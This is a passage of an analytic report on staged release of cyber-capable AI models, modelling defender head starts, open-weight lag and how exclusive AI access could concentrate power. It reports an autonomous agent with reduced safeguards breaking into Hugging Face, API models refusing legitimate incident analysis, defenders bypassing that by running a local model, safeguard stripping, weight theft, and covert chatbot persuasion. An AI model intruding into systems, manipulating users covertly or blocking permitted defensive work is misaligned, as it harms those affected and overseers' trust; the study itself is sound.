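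Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards. They begin with the last round and work out the best move for each side in every possible situation, given that the other side also plays its best. This yields the defender's expected result for each window. The lab then picks the window with the highest payoff,

U = u − c × ℓ

Here u is the defender's welfare, which falls as the damage it suffers and the cost of its work rise. ℓ is the number of rounds the attacker goes without the model, and c is the lab's cost for each of those rounds.

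Much of the outcome depends on how many rounds each side needs. A step that succeeds with probability p in each round takes 1/p rounds on average. With Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the chance of finding a flaw at 0.31 per round and the chance of writing an exploit at 0.26, so the attacker needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 rounds. The defender has the same chance of finding the flaw, but must then write a patch (0.31 per round), test it successfully (0.37 per round) and spend one more round shipping it, for an average total of about 10 rounds.

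The table repeats this calculation for each model in the paper. The calculation does not come from the paper. It uses only the average rates and leaves out attackers' use of published patches.

| Model in use | Attacker ready (rounds) | Defender ships (rounds) | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on both sides | 39.3 | 34.7 | Defender, by 4.6 |
| o4-mini on both sides | 22.6 | 21.0 | Defender, by 1.6 |
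| Opus 4.5 on both sides | 14.2 | 15.0 | Attacker, by 0.8 |
| Opus 4.6 on both sides | 11.7 | 13.2 | Attacker, by 1.5 |
| Mythos Preview on both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 | Attacker, by 3.1 |
| Mythos Preview for the defender, Opus 4.6 for the attacker | 11.7 | 10.2 | Defender, by 1.5 |

If the attacker is limited to Opus 4.6, the defender goes from about three weeks behind to a week and a half ahead. Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer route, but on these averages a defender with GPT-4o shipped first despite having more steps to complete. Models then improved faster at attacking than at defending, which put the attacker ahead. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the chance of writing an exploit rose more than sixfold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rose a little over threefold. If a future model improved mostly at testing patches, an immediate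 public release could favour defenders again. Each new model therefore needs its own assessment instead of a fixed delay for all of them.

Shipping a patch first does not make anyone safe straight away. With a lead of a week and a half, defenders have patched only about a sixth of the machines by the time the attacker is ready.

A head start is also worthwhile in the full game, which includes the attacker's use of published patches. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview together, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare hardly changes. Landolt and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which everyone runs and nobody gets anywhere. With two flaws to fix, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or 168 days, which brings attack frequency back down to 0.27. Compared with public release, it also raises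 the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage an attacker does in a week when no machine has the patch. The lab loses 1.2 units from the delay.

To test how much their results depend on their estimates, Landolt and colleagues varied the rates at random and solved the game for a single flaw 150 times for each step from one model to the next. Giving the defender some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of these runs, with the highest share for Mythos Preview. The median head start for that model was 12 rounds, or 84 days.

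Anthropic's actual window was 63 days if it ended with the release of Fable 5 in June. But in September, about five months after Glasswing began, Fable's classifiers still kept the public from using it to write exploits. So safeguards can extend a head start in one field after the public can use the model for other purposes. The game doesn't include this option, which Landolt and colleagues suggest adding in future work.

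### Weak points in the model

The success rates are estimates from GPT-5.1, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues had the model play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and gave each persona benchmark results and the models' system cards. Each persona then estimated the chance that one step would succeed in one week. Because the personas all run on the same model, they probably share many of its mistakes, so the differences between them understate the real uncertainty. The range of 80% to 95% indicates that the conclusion holds despite these disagreements, but it would not reveal an error that all five made.

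The cost of delay is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues found no public data for it, so they tried a range of values and picked one where the choice of window was not trivial. For Mythos Preview, a head start was the best choice at every cost they tried, but its length changed with the cost. The finding that defenders should go first is therefore much more secure than the figure of 168 days.

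Patches may also spread more slowly than they do in the game. Companies in the software sector take 63 days on average to fix a known flaw, but the paper uses this figure as the time by which every machine has the patch. If patches spread at a steady rate and reached every machine by day 63, the average wait would be only about 32 days.

In the game, an attacker cannot turn to a rival's model, a stolen copy or open weights during the window. A single defender represents everyone who maintains software, so they all receive the new model on the first day. In practice, Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such capabilities. A maintainer outside the programme has to use Opus 4.6, as does the attacker. That maintainer has no head start and, by the calculation above, ships a week and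 a half after the attacker is ready. If everyone had Mythos Preview, the delay would be longer, at three weeks.

The game also leaves out the work that delayed Glasswing most. Its defender finds a flaw and starts patching it at once, but an open-source maintainer has to wait for Anthropic to report it, often after an outside firm has confirmed it. If this wait averaged two weeks, the defender would ship after 12.2 rounds instead of 10.2 and would lose its lead even over an attacker with Opus 4.6. Paying more people to review and patch flaws might then protect the public better than a longer window.

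### Who chooses the defenders

A company that gives some defenders a head start also decides which ones go without. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also pointed out that selective access lets the companies earn money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from criminals. OpenAI presented its own programme as more open. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", but OpenAI still decides who receives its least restricted models.

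The choice of partners can distort competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security products, and their competitors had reason to worry that customers would prefer a firm with access to Mythos. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also partners, and they offer Claude through their cloud services. This doesn't prove that Anthropic chose badly, since all five companies protect a great many people. But outsiders could not check the later choices because Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Secrecy may help security, because criminals could use a list of members to work out whose accounts are worth stealing.

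Giving large organisations access first is easy to justify when a single patch can protect millions of people. A dentist's office probably gains more from Microsoft's access to Mythos than it would from its own, because Microsoft can fix the software the office runs. This reasoning fails for organisations with unusual or home-made software that no large vendor maintains. It also fails for small security firms. A firm without an accreditation or similar credential can get Red Team Access only if it has existed for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. A talented newcomer may meet none of these requirements, and neither company accepts individual applicants for the tiers that allow the most advanced work.

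The companies have tried to reach smaller defenders in other ways. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products from other firms that, like Claude Security, will run Mythos in the background and give customers only the result, such as a patch or an alert. In the same announcement, Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software. The credits pay for the use of Claude, but the figures from Glasswing suggest that maintainers' time is scarcer.

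Published selection rules would deal with part of the objection. In 2024 Kembery and Reed found no criteria for who counted as trusted in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI now lists the factors it considers, including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, but does not explain how much each one counts. Anthropic's October rules are more specific, so a penetration-testing firm can estimate its chances before it applies. Proponents of differential access also want the developer to set a goal before selecting anyone, such as reducing the flaws in widely used open-source libraries. Outsiders could then judge whether the chosen defenders suited the goal. A published end date for the window would also help, because excluded defenders would know how long they had to prepare.

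Even with good rules, the company judges its own customers and competitors. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually take over such projects. The idea resembles the staged release board that researchers proposed in 2021. An independent body would have less reason to favour paying customers, but it would need enough technical staff to decide quickly. If it took two months to admit a defender, most of a 12-week head start would be gone.

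## Whom a delay holds back

A head start for defenders ends when attackers get a comparable capability elsewhere. They might use a rival's model, download open weights, train a copy on the original model's outputs, or steal the original. A state agency can try all of these at once, while a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software will probably have to wait for a free model that runs on an ordinary computer. Withholding a model may therefore delay most defenders longer than it delays skilled attackers.

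### How far behind open models are

Open weights are the easiest route to measure, because their release dates and test scores are public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared them with closed models in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

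Other estimates range from three to ten months. The research group Epoch AI publishes a series of them on its page *Open-weight models*, and *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
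| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Open models look weaker on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to tests that anyone can download. It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures for the lag fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch's October estimate for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly AI report, found that the best closed model's lead on one leaderboard grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

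In October 2026 one Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer to the frontier. When Moonshot launched it through its API, the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026). Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and did. Five days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

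Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. Such filtering is harder to undo than refusals, because removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it what it never learned. But someone with the missing material could train the model on it.

Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3. In August it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That gave defenders very little time. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A month earlier, Anthropic's safeguards still kept the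 public from writing exploits with Fable 5.1, but they could not prevent anyone from using GLM-5.3 to do so.

Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from the spread of such models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the June warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, to mean that governments no longer expected to keep these capabilities from attackers. That conclusion was premature, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and rated it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A month later, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* judged that Kimi K3 probably lacked the dangerous cyber capabilities of Mythos.

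A six-month lag is nearly three times the 63 days that Anthropic restricted Mythos-level capability, so open weights alone probably didn't make that restriction useless. They are a much bigger problem for a company that hopes to keep a capability exclusive for years. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that even a seven-month American lead matters because the United States can strengthen its defences in that time.

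Governments could lengthen the lag. In July the United States seemed about to add Chinese AI companies to a trade blacklist, and Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on open weights, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, many defenders and small-time criminals would lose their main substitute, though a state agency would still have its other routes.

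### What last year's capability costs

Once a capability exists, the price of using it drops quickly. Epoch AI examined results on six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 each year.

The speed depends heavily on what one measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price at five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics test and only about a threefold fall on another. Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the milestone. It was less sure that the fastest falls would continue, because they were the most recent. At tenfold a year, an attack that costs $10,000 in computing today would cost $1,000 in a year and $100 in two years. At fivefold, it would cost $2,000 and then $400.

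These figures cover older capabilities, and people who want the best model at any given time get little relief from falling prices. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, so they use more tokens, and *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that what buyers pay has stagnated even though each token costs less. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that prices for the strongest models are also falling less than prices for weaker ones.

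Cheaper models matter least to a state agency, which can easily afford the $85 that AISI's simulated network attack cost with Opus 4.6. They matter a great deal to people with little money, such as a volunteer who wants to check code or a teenager who wants to break into a school's network. On the tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later.

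Over time, a given level of capability also requires less powerful hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Someone who runs a model at home needs no account, and no provider sees what they ask.

### Copies and leaks

Competitors can distil a hosted model from its answers, so its capabilities can spread even if the company publishes nothing. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, according to a Reuters headline in the show notes of Risky Business, a security podcast. The same notes link to a guide to buying cheap Claude tokens in China. Such resale weakens any control based on identity, because the person the company checked may not be the one using the model.

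Filters limit what a competitor can copy. If a classifier stops a model from writing exploits, nobody can collect those exploits as training data. Reasoning and general programming skill are harder to protect because paying customers need them. Better protection would probably not stop Chinese companies from catching up. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for Z.ai's progress is that the company is very good at building models.

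Stealing a model's weights would give an attacker the most, because stolen weights work without any filter. Public evidence of such theft is weak. AW Signals (2026), an anonymous news digest, mentioned in April that a restricted hacking tool had leaked outside the group meant to have it, but a leak of access would not necessarily include the weights. Few criminals could break into a frontier lab, but a state intelligence service might, which is another reason to expect a delay to hold different groups back for different lengths of time.

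### The adaptation buffer

If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, a delay is useful mainly for what people do during it. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do with AI and ends when the capability becomes widely available. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers it as an alternative to keeping dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely.

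Toner argues that a government can track the frontier by watching the few companies able to afford the largest training runs. To stop novices from hacking a power grid, however, it has to control a fixed level of capability, which becomes cheaper every year. She asks the reader to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute likewise attributes the partial success of nuclear controls to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

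Companies and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by foreseeing the danger sooner. Toner supports the existing practice in which companies keep the newest models private and comparable open models follow months or years later. As an example of foreseeing the danger sooner, suppose open-weight models match a new hacking model six months after its announcement. If testers warned of the capability three months before the announcement, defenders would have nine months to prepare instead of six, without anyone delaying the capability's spread.

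Toner wants governments to use the time to help power and water companies improve their security, and to get new AI capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have them. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening synthetic DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and building vaccine factories that can scale up quickly. A six-month buffer may be enough to patch a browser, but much of this work, including building vaccine factories, takes years.

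She acknowledges that the plan could fail if several threats arrive at once. It could also fail if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, because the buffer would then end without warning. She also excludes the danger that AI systems escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

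A company can sell public access to a hosted model and still preserve the buffer by using filters to restrict the model's most dangerous capabilities. The institutions that need to adapt can learn from using the filtered model. The buffer for the restricted capabilities then depends on how well the filters work and how soon somebody publishes an unfiltered equivalent.

### When attackers wait less than defenders

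Toner treats the end of the buffer as a single date, but different groups may get a substitute at different times. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. In its scenario, a company has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and has to decide how to release it. Skilled attackers look for substitutes if the company withholds it. Opportunists use only what is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who each protect different software.

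If the company withholds its model, a skilled attacker finds a substitute after a random waiting time, and so does a defender. Commey assumes that these waiting times are exponential, which means that the chance of finding a substitute in the next month stays the same however long the search has already lasted. The rate is λS for skilled attackers and λD for defenders. A group with rate λ has a substitute by year t with probability

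1 − e^(−λt)

and waits 1/λ years on average. Rates for separate routes add up. If rivals' releases gave attackers a rate of 0.75 and theft a further 0.20, their total rate would be 0.95.

That total is also Commey's baseline rate for skilled attackers, who wait 1.05 years on average. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years. Both rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the model.

To compare how long each group has the capability, Commey counts later years for less, at a discount rate ρ. A group's discounted access time under restriction is

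A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Access time under restriction rises with λ, so restriction gives skilled attackers more access time than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. At the baseline, with ρ at 0.35, skilled attackers have the capability for 2.09 discounted years and defenders for 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86. Restriction shortens access by 0.77 discounted years for skilled attackers and 0.95 for defenders.

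A policymaker may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. If the company releases the model now, everybody will have it by then, but the release will have helped only those who would otherwise still be without a substitute. If q is the usefulness of the capability, the expected addition is q × e^(−λt).

| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year, without release | What release adds at one year | What release adds at two years |
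|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers (λS = 0.95) | 61% | 0.39q | 0.15q |
| Defenders (λD = 0.70) | 50% | 0.50q | 0.25q |
| Opportunists (rate near zero) | Close to 0% | Nearly all of q | Nearly all of q |

Release gives more capability to defenders than to skilled attackers, and the most to opportunists. Suppose a unit of capability does as much harm with skilled attackers as it prevents with defenders. At one year, the net benefit from these two groups is then 0.11q. Opportunists cancel that benefit if a unit of capability does even an eighth as much harm with them as with skilled attackers. Anthropic's misuse records show that some people take advantage of easy access, but nobody has measured how much harm such people would do with a stronger model.

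The comparison also assumes that the capability is equally useful for attack and defence. In Commey's baseline it is slightly more useful to attackers, which narrows the gap to 0.43 against 0.47. If it were five times as useful to attackers, release could help them more than it helped defenders, even if attackers found substitutes much faster.

### Which group really waits longer

No one has measured λS or λD. The lag of open weights is a poor stand-in for either because it is the number of months between two releases, not the time until a given group can use the second one. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended running the model on at least 64 AI processors, which a national laboratory has but a small hospital doesn't. The hospital could rent the model from a cloud company, but it would also need permission to send its data there and staff to act on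 the results.

Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated and thinks attackers move faster, since a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. He thinks companies should not publish the weights of dangerous models. In Commey's terms, Papadatos's claim is about how quickly people turn access into results, and it can count against release even when attackers would find a substitute first.

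Defenders could also find a substitute first, because a company can openly buy a rival's product, while a criminal has to hide and get around the filters. Commey works through a case in which attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5. After a year, release then adds 0.82q for attackers and only 0.22q for defenders. Many defenders in 2026 could buy strong models from several competing companies, so this case may fit ordinary firms better than the baseline does, though perhaps not volunteers or poor hospitals.

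In the extreme case, a state already has an equivalent model, so withholding another does not limit that state but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Even then, restriction can be worthwhile. In Commey's model, release is the worse policy if the opportunistic misuse or irreversible loss it allows is severe enough, however quickly skilled attackers find substitutes.

### Whether defenders finish in time

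Selected defenders who receive a model early are protected only once they have put it to use. Landolt and colleagues' game gave attackers no way to obtain a substitute during the window. Commey allows for one. If defenders finish at rate μ and the public gets the model after τ years, the probability that a defender finishes before both the public release and the attackers' first substitute is

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

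The fraction is the chance that the defender beats the attacker in a race without a deadline. The second factor is the chance that one of them finishes before the deadline.

| Situation | Defender's average time | Attacker's average time | Window | Chance of a real head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (μ = 2.5, λS = 0.95) | 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 1 year | 0.70 |
| Baseline with Project Glasswing's window | 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 63 days | 0.33 |
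| Faster substitution (μ = 2.5, λS = 2) | 4.8 months | 6 months | 1 year | 0.55 |
| Slow deployment and fast substitution (μ = 0.5, λS = 4) | 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 0.11 |

The last row is Commey's own example, and the others apply his formula to his baseline and to two variations on it. In the last row, a longer window would hardly help, because even an unlimited one would give defenders only a one-in-nine chance. Faster deployment would help much more. If defenders took 4.8 months instead of two years, their chance in a one-year window would rise to 0.38.

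A calendar date is therefore a poor basis for planning a delay. Commey recommends tying the delay to milestones such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not install them alone. He also recommends that companies review a delay when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model or the cost of running one falls sharply. A company that commits to a long delay in advance may end up withholding something that attackers already have.

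### Four policies and two thousand cases

Commey then compares four policies. Under controlled access, few people ever get the model. Under a defender-first policy, selected defenders get it for up to two years, and then the company publishes the weights with safeguards. Under the other two, the company publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with hardly any. He assumes that skilled attackers strip safeguards from open weights, but that safeguards still deter many opportunists.

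Each policy's welfare score is its benefits, such as privacy and competition, minus the harm from attacks and any loss the company cannot reverse. Because the inputs are uncertain, Commey calculated the scores for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread across ranges he chose. Safeguarded open weights scored highest in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

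A share of 43.6% doesn't mean that safeguarded open weights have a 43.6% chance of being the best policy, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. If the true values all lay in one small part of the ranges, a single policy might always be best. The results changed a lot when Commey repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges.

| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Main ranges | Wide ranges |
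|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights, at once or after a defender-first window | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Within the main ranges, controlled access won 2.5% of the cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Attackers' speed mattered less. Controlled access won 25.3% of the cases in the quarter where they found substitutes most slowly and 12.9% in the quarter where they found them fastest. When choosing between control and release, it would therefore be especially useful to know how many people would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

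### The option the model leaves out

Free tiers and APIs give almost everyone filtered, hosted access to a model. None of Commey's four policies does this. His only permanently hosted policy reaches few defenders (0.18, on a scale where open weights score 1), and his policies with wide reach all end in publishing the weights. Applying his results to ChatGPT or Claude requires changing several terms.

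A provider can still withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, although it cannot take back answers it has already delivered or a copy that a competitor has distilled. Commey assigns safeguarded open weights a penalty of 0.38 units because nobody can withdraw them. Hosted safeguards are also harder to remove than those on open weights, so they could deter more opportunists and deny some of the capability to skilled attackers.

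In exchange, users lose privacy and local control, because they have to send their data to the provider, which can change the model or cut them off. The provider's filters may also block more defensive work than an open model's removable safeguards do. Reach would also be below 1, since free users mostly get smaller models.

The table shows how much these changes could matter. The first four baseline scores are Commey's. The rest apply his formulas to the baseline, treating filtered hosted access as safeguarded open weights that the company can recall, and then changing one further assumption at a time. Scores closer to zero are better. The last column counts only harm, irreversible loss and the drawbacks of delay. It leaves out general benefits such as competition and portability, most of which have little to do with large-scale harm.

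| Policy | Score at the baseline | Score without general benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.07 | −1.80 |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.11 | −2.08 |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | −1.69 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.96 | −3.10 |
| Filtered hosted access for all | −0.73 | −1.70 |
| The same, with half the general benefits | −1.22 | −1.70 |
| The same, if filters cost defenders 30% of their protection instead of 13% | −1.09 | −2.06 |
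| The same, if filters deter 90% of opportunistic misuse instead of 62% | −0.24 | −1.21 |

Filtered hosted access for all ranks above Commey's four policies at the baseline, but falls below two of them if it provides only half the general benefits. If only safety counts, controlled access rises from third to first among Commey's policies, and filtered hosted access almost ties with it. Hosted access would be clearly ahead with better filters and well behind with clumsier ones. Commey's ranking therefore cannot be applied to free tiers and APIs. Their rank depends mostly on how much misuse the filters prevent and how much legitimate defence they obstruct, and neither figure is known.

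An incident in July 2026 showed that obstruction can be serious. An autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models through their APIs, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's staff finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

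One incident isn't enough to tell how often filters stop defenders, or how long approval through a trusted access programme would have taken. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards on hosted systems, and that defenders have a vetted model ready on their own computers for work that hosted models refuse. Defenders who follow this advice can use a filtered public model most of the time, but in an emergency they depend on someone having published open weights that are good enough.

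## How exclusive access turns into power

A company that withholds a model from attackers and defenders still has it, and so does anyone the company shares it with. The risk from these few people is the reason for including P, the harm that wide access prevents by ensuring that no small group has the capability to itself. In the worst case, a company's executives, the heads of a security agency or a national leader would use the model to seize power.

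### How AI replaces accomplices

Seizing a country has always required many people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Plotters also need officials to draft orders, analysts to identify opponents and technicians to cut off communications, and any of them can warn a journalist.

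A small group could turn exclusive access to frontier AI into power in several steps. It starts with a capability that others lack, such as a model that can break into most government networks. It uses AI agents for work that would otherwise require staff, so fewer people know about the plan and can refuse to help or leak it. Opponents who don't know what the model can do have no reason to prepare for it. If they find out, they have no comparable model to help them trace the intrusions or secure their own systems.

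Suppose a plot fails if even one helper refuses or leaks, and each of n helpers independently cooperates with probability c. The chance that all of them cooperate is c^n. In the table, c is 95%.

| People who must cooperate | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|
| 3 | 86% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

On these assumptions, a plot that needs 100 helpers almost always fails, while one that needs three usually holds together. Plotters improve their chances by recruiting people they trust, but real helpers influence each other, so one open refusal can encourage others to refuse.

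Copies of an AI model are far more alike than soldiers are. If the developer has reliably trained a model to refuse an order to arrest legislators, ten thousand copies will all refuse, but they will all obey if somebody trains that refusal away. The power to refuse therefore moves from the many people who carry out orders to the few who control the model's training and safeguards. If those few relied on AI for every part of a plot, a misaligned AI could easily take it over.

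AI agents in 2026 can do some of the work of programmers and analysts, but they can't physically occupy sites such as airports. A sudden coup by a handful of people would probably require much more capable AI and large numbers of military robots. A leader who already commands the police could gain control more gradually, using AI to watch and obstruct opponents until elections were no longer a threat. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989. With AI to read and summarise intercepted messages, a similar agency might need only a small fraction of that staff.

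### Advantages in the market

A firm with sole use of a better model can gain power without plotting or breaking any law. Suppose an investment firm is the only one with a new model for six months, and the model adds 2% a month to the return on $1 billion. By the end, the firm has gained about $126 million. Once competitors get the model, the extra return disappears because they trade on the same findings, but the firm keeps the money. It may have spent some of that money on computing capacity or on buying smaller rivals, and such advantages can last for years after the head start ends.

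A firm that uses exclusive access to a frontier model to take customers from its competitors creates a problem of fairness and competition. This becomes a safety problem if the firm grows rich enough to control the people who should supervise it, for example by funding their election campaigns or buying the newspapers that would report on it. Wide access is a better remedy for the economic problem than for a coup, because competitors with the same model can win back customers. It does less to stop a coup because citizens with the same model as the government still can't command the police.

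### Persuading voters

In a democracy, a group can also gain power by changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

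| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them, but they caught up only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

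In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

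For a group seeking power, needing fewer people may matter more than the few extra points. A million conversations of the typical 14 minutes would keep about 130 canvassers busy for a year, and any of them could refuse the job or talk to the press. AI could hold the same conversations for less than $200,000 at Fable 5.2's list prices, assuming each conversation has six replies of about 300 words. Someone would still have to get a million people to take part.

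The models in these experiments were on general sale, so an opposing campaign could have used them too. But as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the company that supplies both sides could gain influence even if every user had equal access, because it can decide which positions its models will argue for.

A supplier could also try to influence its users covertly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with a chatbot service they built. Registered voters in three US states used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an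 unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 achieved by one open conversation. Support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 points with the open conversation, and the 1-point shift was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the service. People who were likely to encounter it more often were no more persuaded.

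The comparison somewhat understates the effect of covert persuasion, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately but often measured the effect of covert remarks days or weeks later. Among participants who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about three times as large, but still less than a third of the open one.

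A company with sole control of a popular chatbot would therefore gain little by secretly changing the chatbot's instructions, and it might lose customers. In the study by Velez and colleagues, participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Outsiders could also catch the company by asking the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers. However, the researchers tested only one issue and did not train their models to be more persuasive, so a determined company might do better, and even a one-point shift could decide a close election.

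### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government may want to use a model without the limits its developer sets. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than the public gets. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses.

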